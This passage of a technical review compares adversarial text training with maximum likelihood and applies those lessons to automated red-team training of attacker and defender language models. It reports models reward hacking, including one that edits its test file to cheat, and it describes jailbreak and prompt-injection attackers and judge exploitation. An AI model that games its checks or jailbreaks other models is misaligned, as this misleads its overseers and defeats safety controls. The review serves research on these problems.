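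The last row matters most for text GANs. The reinforcement-learning methods used the reference translations only to compute scores, while maximum likelihood trained on every token in them and did best. This fits the shared-gradient argument that, when real examples are available, training on them directly uses more of their information.

Both translation studies used a fixed reward, so applying their findings to text GANs is an inference. The peakiness effect fits SeqGAN best, because SeqGAN's rewards are always positive and it has no reward baseline. The effect fits ScratchGAN, whose rewards can be negative, less well. Training SeqGAN with a constant reward would test this directly, but neither study did so.

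### Removing the unreliable tail

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) traced much of the nonsense in sampled text to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely at a given step but together have too much probability. If 30,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in a million, the model picks one of them at 3% of steps, and a 100-token text has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

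Their remedy was nucleus sampling, the method that ColdGANs later used. With a threshold $p$, it keeps the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ for which

$$\sum_{x \in V^{(p)}} P(x \mid x_{1:i-1}) \ge p$$

Nucleus sampling then rescales the probabilities in the set to sum to one and samples from them. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and the threshold is 0.9, the first three are kept, with probabilities of about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. A temperature of 0.5 would instead give about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. This nearly removes the last token but also makes the third much rarer, although it was a reasonable choice. The size of the nucleus also depends on the context. It might contain one token after "New York Stock" and hundreds after "She bought a", whereas top-k sampling always keeps the same number.

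Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters). The model assigned lower probability to text from plain sampling than to human writing, and text from nucleus sampling came closest to human writing in probability. Nucleus sampling also scored best overall in an evaluation that combined human ratings with a statistical measure of diversity.

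*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason for this kind of method. It proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could occur in real text.

Researchers wanted discriminators to reduce the number of sentences that nobody would write. Cautious sampling therefore achieves much of this without any training, and the user can adjust it at any time. A GAN can use it too, so it doesn't prove that maximum likelihood trains a better model, but it means that a GAN gains no advantage just by avoiding unlikely text.

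*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) argues that sampling methods can't repair what the model has failed to learn, and reports that they fail to produce high-quality text when the input largely determines the output, as in summarisation. In Arora and colleagues' study, nucleus sampling had more excess error than plain sampling. *Straight to the Gradient* also describes an alternative, unlikelihood training, which keeps the maximum-likelihood loss and adds a penalty for giving probability to unwanted tokens, so it needs no discriminator either.

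### Cost, tuning and scale

Maximum likelihood also takes much less compute per update. A Transformer can compute its predictions for every position in a real text in one pass, and each prediction has a target. A policy-gradient generator must first write the text token by token and have it scored, and SeqGAN also requires rollouts and retraining the discriminator.

Maximum-likelihood models are also easier to tune, because the loss on held-out text shows whether the model is still improving, even if it misses the accumulated errors that Arora and colleagues measured. A GAN's losses are harder to interpret, since the generator's loss can rise just because the discriminator has improved. GANs also varied considerably more than language models in Semeniuta and colleagues' experiments. A team with a fixed budget could therefore get a good language model more reliably than a good GAN, whichever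 method could produce the better model at its best.

Maximum likelihood training also improves predictably with more data and larger networks. A Transformer trained by He and colleagues had a perplexity of 27.81 with half of WikiText-103 and 24.02 with all of it. Semeniuta and colleagues trained language models with 32, 256 and 1,024 hidden units, and the larger ones generally did better on both perplexity and measures of the generated text. GPT-2 was trained with the same objective on 40 gigabytes of web text, far more than the EMNLP news collection contains.

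Every extra page of text gives a model trained by maximum likelihood additional exact targets. In a text GAN, extra pages improve the discriminator, but the generator still learns only from the scores on its own samples. This suggests that maximum likelihood's lead would have grown with scale, though the evidence is indirect. Che and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning with a changing discriminator seemed very unstable and did not work on large datasets. In translation, the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that reinforcement learning had trouble improving on stronger systems, and cited one case where gains in BLEU did not show up in human evaluation. The gains from ColdGANs also shrank when the starting network was larger.

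There is some evidence on the other side. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, agreed that reinforcement learning was unstable with deep networks and large datasets, but still used it to set a record on a large Chinese–English task. Their reward did not come from an adversarial discriminator that changed during training, so the result doesn't show that a text GAN would scale. However, a stronger pretrained generator would produce more good samples for a discriminator to reward, which might make adversarial training easier at larger scale.

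## Does adversarial training beat maximum likelihood when both start from a pretrained model?

When both methods start from a pretrained chat model, maximum likelihood followed by adversarial training has usually scored slightly better than maximum likelihood alone. Most of the evidence comes from distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). However, a simpler method without a discriminator seems to do about as well in a tenth of the training time. Discriminators are more clearly useful alongside a task reward, where they discourage a model from earning the reward in unnatural ways.

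### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Companies that sell access to their largest models often show customers the generated text but not the model's probabilities. A student model trained to imitate such a teacher has only samples to learn from, just as text GANs had only real sentences. The standard method, sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD), trains the student by maximum likelihood on the teacher's answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), in which the student is the generator and a discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's.

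GAD begins with a one-epoch warm-up. The student trains by maximum likelihood on the teacher's answers, exactly as in SeqKD, while the discriminator starts learning to tell the two models apart. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output layer, which gives each answer a single score $D(y)$. For a teacher answer $y_t$ and a student answer $y_s$ to the same prompt, it minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard loss for pairwise comparisons:

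$$-\log \sigma\left(D(y_t) - D(y_s)\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are 3 and 1, the discriminator assigns an 88% probability to the first answer being the teacher's. Only the difference matters, so the discriminator doesn't have to classify each answer separately as real or generated.

Two epochs of adversarial training follow. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator's scores serve as rewards. A policy-gradient method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each score with the others for the same prompt:

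$$A_i = \frac{D(y_i) - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The result is the answer's advantage, which replaces the raw reward in the policy gradient. Four answers scored 1, 2, 2 and 3 have advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Subtracting the mean gives each prompt its own baseline, which SeqGAN lacked. The discriminator also trains on the new answers, each paired with the teacher's, so the reward changes along with the student.

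### GAD against SeqKD

Chi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters as students. They trained on about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For the main evaluation, another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then rated that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The reported score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings combined, so 50 means equal ratings. If the reference gets an 8, a score of 51.5 means the student got about 8.5.

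The table gives scores on held-out LMSYS prompts and the average over three other prompt collections not used in training (Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna).

| Student | LMSYS: original | SeqKD | GAD | Other prompts: original | SeqKD | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
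| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

GAD beat SeqKD for every student on all four tests. Its lead was 0.5 to 1.6 points on LMSYS and 1.1 to 1.9 points on the other prompts. On those other prompts, SeqKD barely helped the Qwen students and made the largest one slightly worse. When human raters compared the answers of three students, GAD won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost all match-ups.

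The discriminator had to keep learning. In one experiment, Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator on a warmed-up student's answers, froze it, and used it as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that scored well but looked nothing like the teacher's. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that earn a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. When the discriminator kept training, the student showed no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps.

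Warm-up mattered too, mainly for the discriminator. The Qwen2.5-7B student scored 49.0 on LMSYS without the discriminator's warm-up, slightly below SeqKD's 49.2. When the student skipped its own warm-up, which was maximum-likelihood training on the teacher's text, it scored 49.7. It could skip this step because it was already a capable chat model. A larger discriminator did not help either student tested, which fits the older finding that the generator and discriminator need to stay balanced.

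### Replacing the discriminator with old answers

GAD is expensive because the student keeps writing new answers and a second model of the same size trains alongside it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, asked whether the answers have to be new. Their method collects one answer per prompt from the original student before any training. After a maximum-likelihood warm-up, the student trains on pairs of answers by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model:

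$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{q_\theta(y^+)}{q_w(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{q_\theta(y^-)}{q_w(y^-)}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the teacher's answer, $y^-$ is the original student's answer, $q_\theta$ is the student being trained, and $q_w$ is the student after its warm-up. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the student close to $q_w$. Each update raises the log-probability of $y^+$ and lowers that of $y^-$. Raising $y^+$ is a weighted maximum-likelihood update, so the student still gets an exact target for every token. Lowering $y^-$ gives the student examples of its own text to avoid, which maximum likelihood does not provide.

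SODA, the simpler method, matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test, with an average lead of 0.9 points. SODA trained the 7B student in about 4 hours on eight processors, compared with about 40 for GAD, and used 27% less memory.

But the comparison was indirect, because Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the GAD paper, where the students sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.8. SODA's students always chose the most probable token, and GPT-4o judged each pair of answers in both orders to reduce bias. These differences could account for some of the 0.9 points. The results also leave out the 14B student, which had GAD's highest scores. SODA may well be as good as GAD, but the evidence that it is better is weak.

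SODA works best when the rejected examples are the student's own old answers. On LMSYS, the Qwen2.5-3B student scored 49.2 with these, 48.0 with another model's answers and 47.7 with deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini. Replacing the rejected answers with fresh ones at step 100 lowered the score to 48.5, and doing so at step 200 lowered it to 47.8. Chen and colleagues explain that DPO treats every rejected answer as clearly worse than the teacher's, which becomes less true as the student improves. For the same reason, they warn that the method may not suit students with 72 billion parameters or more.

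This seems to conflict with GAD's failure when its discriminator was frozen. A likely explanation is that GAD's student keeps generating text during training, so it can find new answers that an outdated discriminator wrongly scores highly. SODA's student trains only on answers collected in advance, so it can't search for these errors.

### A discriminator that forgets

Two studies from September 2026 kept the discriminator and tried to improve its signal. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) points out that GAD's discriminator trains only on answers from the latest version of the student. If the student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer, the discriminator no longer trains on invented facts and may not penalise them if they return.

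They also derived the best possible score for an answer $y$:

$$D^*(y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{q(y)} + c$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of student answers that the discriminator trains on, and $c$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. If $q$ is the current student, the average of the logarithm over the student's answers is minus the reverse KL. An ideal GAD, before GRPO rescales the rewards, would therefore minimize the reverse KL, the objective Huszár wanted in 2015. The direction of the KL divergence matters because a 3B student can't fully match GPT-5. In a small simulation by Chi and colleagues, the SeqKD student spread its probability over all the teacher's outputs, while the GAD student concentrated on those it could reproduce.

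The remedy is to draw half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, while the student's own update still uses only new answers. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives a good type of answer 80% of the time and a bad type 20%. The current student does the reverse, but recent versions of the student gave each type half the time. A discriminator trained only on current answers scores the good type 2.77 points above the bad one. Mixing in the older answers reduces the gap to 2.01, so the reward depends less on a single version of the student. GRPO would cancel this change when a prompt's answers get only two distinct scores, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Any benefit has to come from prompts whose answers get more than two distinct scores.

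Ma and colleagues retrained GAD and gave both versions the same number of discriminator examples and updates. Three judges evaluated each student's answers. The table shows averages over the four tests.

| Student | Judge | SeqKD | GAD | Persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
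| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Persistent negatives beat GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test, by 1 to 2 points on average. In one run, the discriminator did worse than chance on new answers in one of 748 checks with persistent negatives, compared with six without them. Similar measures had made little or no difference to ColdGANs and ScratchGAN. They may help GAD more because its student and discriminator change faster, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

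### Scores that are too close together

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, found a different fault. The discriminator learns to separate the teacher's answers from the student's, but GRPO uses only the differences in score among the student's answers. The Bradley–Terry loss does nothing to preserve those differences, and for a given average student score it is lowest when all the student's scores are equal. If the teacher's answer scores 2, two student answers that both score 0 give an average loss of 0.13, while scores of 1 and −1 give 0.18, even though only the second pair distinguishes the better answer from the worse.

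Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the differences that remain. Two answers whose scores differ by 0.01 get nearly the same advantages as two whose scores differ by 10, so a tiny error in the discriminator can reverse a full-sized update. In a complete GAD run, the spread of scores was less than 15% of the typical spread for about 8.5% of prompts, and this share hardly changed during training.

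The remedy has two parts. While the discriminator trains, a penalty pulls the sorted scores for each prompt towards the spacing of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Before the student's update, a second step standardises the scores and raises their size to the power 1.5, keeping the sign. A standardised score of 2 becomes 2.83, while 0.5 shrinks to 0.35, so clear differences count for more and doubtful ones for less. Together the two steps add about 0.1% to the training time. These are the LMSYS scores with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge:

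| Student | SeqKD | GAD | GAD with reshaped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.06 | 48.44 | 50.19 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.43 | 46.05 | 47.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.99 | 46.51 | 49.07 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.04 | 42.57 | 44.68 |

Ordinary GAD did worse than SeqKD for the smallest student, but the reshaped version beat both methods for all four students. It also came first with a second teacher, Doubao-Seed-2.0, and with a different set of training prompts. The reshaped version's two parts seem to depend on each other. After one adversarial epoch, the Qwen2.5-3B student scored 47.52 with the penalty alone, compared with 48.44 with ordinary GAD. Doubling the number of answers sampled per prompt raised GAD's score for the Llama-3.2-1B student only from 42.57 to 42.71.

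Both September studies compared their methods with SeqKD and GAD but not with SODA, so it is unknown whether the improved forms of GAD are worth the extra resources they require.

### Discriminators alongside a task reward

In distillation, the teacher's text defines the whole goal, and maximum likelihood can learn from it directly. Other tasks have a goal that examples alone may not teach, such as writing code that passes its tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on an automatic check of this kind, but it ignores everything the check does not measure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, introduced VARL, which multiplies the check by a discriminator's score:

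$$R(y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \times D(\phi(y))$$

The reward is the product of two factors. The first is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails, so a natural-looking answer that fails gets no reward. The second is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output came from the demonstrations, which people wrote for two of the three tasks. The discriminator's input may be only some features of the output, $\phi(y)$, such as a summary of a story instead of its full text.

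The discriminator also makes overused patterns less rewarding. Suppose 10% of human stories and 50% of the model's have an ominous tone. If tone were the only feature, an ideal discriminator would score ominous stories at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17 and the others at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64. Ominous stories would then earn about a quarter of the reward of other stories until they became less common. These proportions are close to what happened with RLVR, where more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone.

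On the story task, where a judge compared each story with a human one, VARL raised the model's win rate from 2% to 22%. RLVR's win rate was slightly higher, but its stories were the least varied and the least like human ones. In bug fixing, VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%, and its edits were small, like human ones. RLVR reached a similar accuracy but tended to rewrite whole functions, despite instructions not to. Training on the discriminator's score alone produced small edits but no gain in accuracy, so the discriminator did not replace the tests.

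The third task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. The model trained with RLVR soon learned to do this. VARL raised the true success rate from 20% to 60%, and its model cheated on only about 1% of answers, although 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. Damani and colleagues also tried the common approach of training the model on the demonstrations with maximum likelihood, then applying RLVR with a KL penalty for moving away from that starting point. This model cheated on more than 96% of answers at every penalty strength they tried. Their explanation is that the penalty adds up differences token by token, so it can stay small when a cheating answer reuses most of the usual tokens, whereas a discriminator scores the answer as a whole. A stronger penalty might have prevented more cheating, but it would probably have worsened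 performance on the task somewhat.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to a model that accompanies a live melody with chords. The model must choose each chord before it receives the note that goes with it. Maximum likelihood leaves such a model with exposure bias, since finished scores contain few mistakes to recover from. Reinforcement learning lets it practise recovering, but with a reward for harmony the model learned to repeat a few safe chords. Wu and colleagues therefore added a reward of $-\log(1 - D)$ from a discriminator that is given only the chords.

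To keep the discriminator from becoming too strong, they updated it once for every five updates of the chord model over the first 200 steps. After that, they updated it only when the average reward it had recently given the chord model rose above 1 (a discriminator score of about 0.63). This is nearly the opposite of SeqGAN's best schedule, which trained the discriminator far more than the generator. They tested the model in simulation and with 12 expert musicians, and report that it produced more varied chords, adapted faster and gave the musicians a greater sense of control than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

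In both projects the model learns the skill from the task reward, while the discriminator only has to detect when the model's habits depart from the examples. That is easier than teaching a model to write. It also relies on the model's own output, which maximum likelihood never uses. But the old difficulties remain. When VARL's discriminator was given full stories, it relied on their length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues write that they reduced this instability through engineering effort but did not eliminate it.

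### How far has the verdict changed?

The distillation results qualify, but do not reverse, the 2018 and 2019 finding that text GANs fell behind maximum likelihood. They suggest that a capable pretrained model can gain more from an adversarial stage than from further maximum-likelihood training on the same answers. Three research groups found this on average for most of the student models they tested. This may be because a pretrained student often writes good answers, so rewards are not sparse, and because its answers run to hundreds of tokens, so accumulated errors matter more than in the short sentences of the earlier tests.

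The size of the gain is uncertain because it depends heavily on the judge. In Ma and colleagues' study, GAD led SeqKD by 0.1 points under one judge and 1.9 under another, though both judges scored the same answers from the Qwen2.5-7B student.

Length may also have influenced the scores. On LMSYS prompts, the 14B student trained with GAD wrote an average of 439 tokens, against 319 for SeqKD and 329 for the teacher. GPT-4o was instructed to rate the "level of detail", which could favour longer answers. The GAD student outscored the teacher it was imitating, 52.1 to 51.7, so the score measures something other than successful imitation. The human ratings make it unlikely that GAD's lead is due only to how GPT-4o scores answers, but people may like longer answers too.

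SeqKD could also have been tuned further. Chi and colleagues tried learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and SeqKD did best at the top of that range, so a higher rate might have worked better. Cui and colleagues reused the same rates for smaller students. The GAD paper trained both methods for the same number of epochs, but GAD used far more computation in each adversarial epoch. The paper also chose checkpoints by their GPT-4o scores, the same measure it reported.

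None of the distillation studies plotted quality against variety over a range of temperatures, the test that had overturned many earlier claims for text GANs. This matters because GAD, like a lower temperature, favours a narrower range of answers. When Ma and colleagues had every student choose the most probable token at each step, GAD still led on average, so random sampling does not explain its lead. That may be enough for a chatbot that needs one good answer to each question, but it doesn't show how much of the teacher's variety the student has lost.

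## Which parts of the text-GAN problem return in red-team training?

Red-team training has the same noisy gradients, sparse rewards, changing opponent and loss of variety as a text GAN. But the attacker only has to find inputs that make another model fail. It doesn't have to imitate real text, the goal that gave maximum likelihood its main advantage. Developers usually want to keep the model being attacked, not the attacker.

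### Attacker, defender and judge

In red-team training, one language model (the attacker) writes an input, a second (the defender) answers it, and a judge scores the answer. The judge is usually another language model or a classifier, though a simple program can check for some failures, such as revealing a secret PIN. The training algorithm then uses the score to update the attacker, the defender or both.

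In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start each round from a short request called a seed. If the seed asks for a program that deletes government files, the attacker rewrites it so that the defender is more likely to comply. If the seed asks for a program that reads public government files, the attacker makes the request look suspicious and wins if the defender refuses. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) also train on prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page, email or file that the defender reads while working for a user.

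In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train an attacker and a defender with opposing rewards, a setup they call "analogous to the generator-discriminator dynamic in GANs". A judge gives each answer to a harmful request an attack reward $\mathcal{A}$ between 0 and 1. The attacker learns to raise $\mathcal{A}$, while the defender's reward is $1 - \mathcal{A}$.

The attacker corresponds to the generator, because both write text meant to defeat an opponent. In a GAN, the discriminator adapts to the generator and also supplies the generator's score. Red-team training splits these roles between the defender, which adapts to the attacker, and the judge, which supplies the attacker's score.

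| | Text GAN | Red-team training |
|---|---|---|
| Writes text to defeat an opponent | Generator | Attacker |
| Adapts to that text | Discriminator | Defender |
| Supplies the score | Discriminator | Judge, usually fixed |
| Standard of success | Text resembles real data | Defender fails by the judge's criteria |
| Model the developers keep | Generator | Defender |

### What carries over

An attack is a sequence of sampled tokens, so backpropagation can't pass gradients from the judge's score to the attacker. The defender then samples its answer, which adds more noise to the reward. An attack that works 30% of the time gets a reward of either 1 or 0 on each attempt. The defender also has to learn from its own sampled text, whereas a GAN's discriminator trains by ordinary backpropagation on labelled examples.

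Most of these projects therefore use policy gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues use GRPO, and Liu and colleagues a variant of REINFORCE. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) prefer a form of DPO in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Their attacker writes two versions of each seed, and a judge picks the more successful one. Because the judge always picks a winner, the attacker gets a signal even when both attacks fail, though the difference between two failures may be due to chance.

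The reward for an attack also changes as the defender learns. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announced the system that Wallace and colleagues built, reports that attacks imitating the defender's own chain of thought worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. This difficulty disappears if only the attacker trains, because the defender then stays the same.

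Loss of variety returns because the average reward doesn't depend on how many kinds of attack the attacker uses. Without any other term in the objective, the best policy is to use only the most successful kind. Many projects add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model $\rho_{\text{ref}}$, and the best attacker is then

$$\rho^*(x) \propto \rho_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\left(R(x)/\beta\right)$$

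where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common at the start, and succeed 80% and 50% of the time. With the success rate as the reward and $\beta = 0.1$, the first kind becomes $e^3 \approx 20$ times as common as the second. A defender trained against this attacker would rarely face the second kind, even though it works half the time.

### Groups without a single success

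GRPO learns by comparing several attacks on the same seed. Suppose one attack in 500 succeeds, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the attacker writes 16 attacks per seed. The probability that all 16 fail is

$$\left(\frac{499}{500}\right)^{16} \approx 0.968$$

In about 97% of groups, every attack therefore gets the same reward, and the attacker learns nothing from the comparison. When a group contains one success, the successful attack has an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. Even a batch of 32 seeds, or 512 attacks, would contain no successes about 36% of the time.

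The same thing happens when every attack succeeds. *LEEPS* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, calls both cases zero-variance groups. The table shows how often a group of 16 would contain both successes and failures.

| Attacks that succeed | Groups with a signal | Groups needed, on average, to find one with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 1 in 500 | 3.2% | 32 |
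| 1 in 50 | 28% | 3.6 |
| 1 in 2 | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 49 in 50 | 28% | 3.6 |
| 499 in 500 | 3.2% | 32 |

The lowest rate in the table is realistic, since OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. The calculation assumes that all seeds are equally hard. If one seed in 50 had a success rate of 10% and the rest never succeeded, the average would still be one in 500, but more than 98% of groups would contain no successful attempt.

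A different baseline does not solve the problem, because any baseline computed from the group gives zero advantage when all the rewards are equal (*Selective Rollout*, 2026). If the loss includes a KL penalty, the penalty alone then drives the update and pulls the attacker back towards its starting point. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) observed the penalty driving the update in this way on 190 maths problems that a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts.

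Some projects discard these groups and sample replacements. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 candidate prompts for every place in the batch, generates 16 answers to each, and keeps only groups with mixed results. At a success rate of one in 500, the mixed groups would fill only about 38% of the batch. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that discarding groups also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate all the discarded answers in full.

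A finer score can help more. Bullwinkel and colleagues' judge rates how closely the answer addresses the harmful request ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$), each from 0 to 10:

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a\,(c + d)}{200}$$

A vague answer with ratings of 6, 1 and 3 scores 0.12, while a refusal scores close to zero. The attacker can learn from this difference even though neither attack really worked. But if the defender flatly refuses all 16 times, the scores are again nearly equal. The judge therefore also scores the attacker's prompt on whether it is coherent, stays on topic and follows the assigned strategy. This gives the attacker some feedback on every attempt, but a well-written prompt may still be a useless attack.

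### Where the comparison breaks down

Both models can write from the start, whereas a SeqGAN generator needed a lot of pre-training before its samples were good enough to learn from. But an attacker's fluent prompts aren't necessarily effective. Before attack training, Bullwinkel and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B attacker succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 15.8% of a set of harmful requests, and their Qwen3.5-9B attacker on none. At the first rate, about three-quarters of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Safety training can also make a model refuse to write attacks at all, so Paulus and colleagues used a version of Llama with its refusals removed.

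A fixed judge gives the same answer the same score throughout training, which makes the reward more stable than a discriminator's. But a fixed judge can't learn to correct its mistakes, which matter most when real successes are rare. If 20 of 10,000 attacks succeed and the judge wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes, about 100 failed attacks earn a reward, five times as many as the real successes. The attacker then mostly learns to exploit the judge's errors. The frozen discriminator in the GAD experiment led to the same kind of reward hacking.

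Developers have had to add rules against such tricks. Bullwinkel and colleagues give a prompt no credit if the attacker has itself answered the harmful request. Wallace and colleagues reject attempts to jailbreak the defender (get it to break its content rules) if the attempt already contains the forbidden material and only asks for a translation.

The attacker also has no data distribution to match. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, apply the original GAN game to a single language model that both generates and discriminates. In theory it ends, like the original, with the model's distribution equal to the data's. Liu and colleagues' game has a different end point:

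$$\min_{\rho} \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

Here the attacker $\rho$ writes a prompt $x$, the defender $\pi$ gives an answer $y$, and $r$ scores that answer from −1 to 1. The average is over the prompts and answers the two models sample. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal scores zero, because it is safe but unhelpful. They prove that every answer is safe at equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If some prompt produced an answer with a negative score, the attacker could use it every time and keep the average below zero. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

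The proof doesn't show that training will reach this point, and it assumes the judge's scores are correct. It also doesn't require a varied attacker. A GAN generator that leaves out half the data has failed, but the red-team game could end with an attacker that uses only a few prompts.

Keeping the defender reverses the usual GAN arrangement, which uses the discriminator only for training. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) is a precedent in language modelling. It trained a small generator to fill in masked words and a larger discriminator to detect which words had been replaced, then discarded the generator and used the discriminator for other language tasks.

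In ELECTRA, Clark and colleagues got a better discriminator when they trained the generator by maximum likelihood than when they trained it adversarially. The adversarial generator guessed the masked word correctly 58% of the time, compared with 65% for the maximum-likelihood one, and put most of its probability on a single word. This suggests that training against a model built to cause errors isn't always best. But ELECTRA's generator was imitating real text, so the result may not apply to red-team attackers.

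Finally, the two players' rewards need not sum to zero. Paulus and colleagues argue that if the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The harmless requests also prevent the defender from succeeding by refusing everything. Wallace and colleagues similarly reward the defender for resisting an attack and completing the user's original task.

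### Five expectations

These similarities and differences suggest five expectations for red-team training, each of which an experiment could contradict.

Attackers rewarded only for success should settle on fewer kinds of attack as training continues. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods usually produced diverse attacks or effective ones, but not both. Researchers need to count strategies as well as wordings, because an attacker can word the same strategy, such as presenting a request as part of a fictional thriller, in many ways. This prediction would be wrong if attackers kept their original range of working strategies through long training runs, with no reward for variety and no change of opponent.

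Learning should stall when either side is far ahead. In one version of ELECTRA, the discriminator sometimes failed to learn anything useful, perhaps because the generator started too far ahead of it. With a binary reward, an attacker that almost never succeeds should improve more slowly per attempt than one that succeeds about half the time. If both improved equally fast, that would count against this prediction.

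Dense feedback, large batches and varied opponents should all help. The text-GAN evidence is strongest for large batches, which gave ScratchGAN its biggest improvement. It is mixed for varied opponents, since training against past versions helped GAD but not the earlier text GANs. In red-team training, varying the defender could also give the attacker more frequent rewards. If the attacker could also earn rewards against a weaker model that fails one time in 20, 56% of its groups of 16 attempts would contain a success against that model, compared with 3% for a model that fails one time in 500. But attacks that work on the weaker model might not work on the stronger one. If removing one of the three aids made no difference in experiments with equal computation, the prediction would be wrong for that aid.

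A well-tuned, fixed set of attacks should be hard to beat as training data for the defender. Maximum likelihood and SODA both did well with data collected in advance, and a fixed set avoids the computation and instability of training an attacker. The analogy is imperfect, because a text generator should imitate the real text it trains on, whereas a defender also has to handle future attacks, and no collection contains all of them. Co-training would prove better than a fixed set if it produced a safer defender with the same computation and equally careful tuning, when both were tested on attacks that neither had trained on. Comparing co-training with a frozen attacker would be a different test, because a frozen attacker can still write new attacks.

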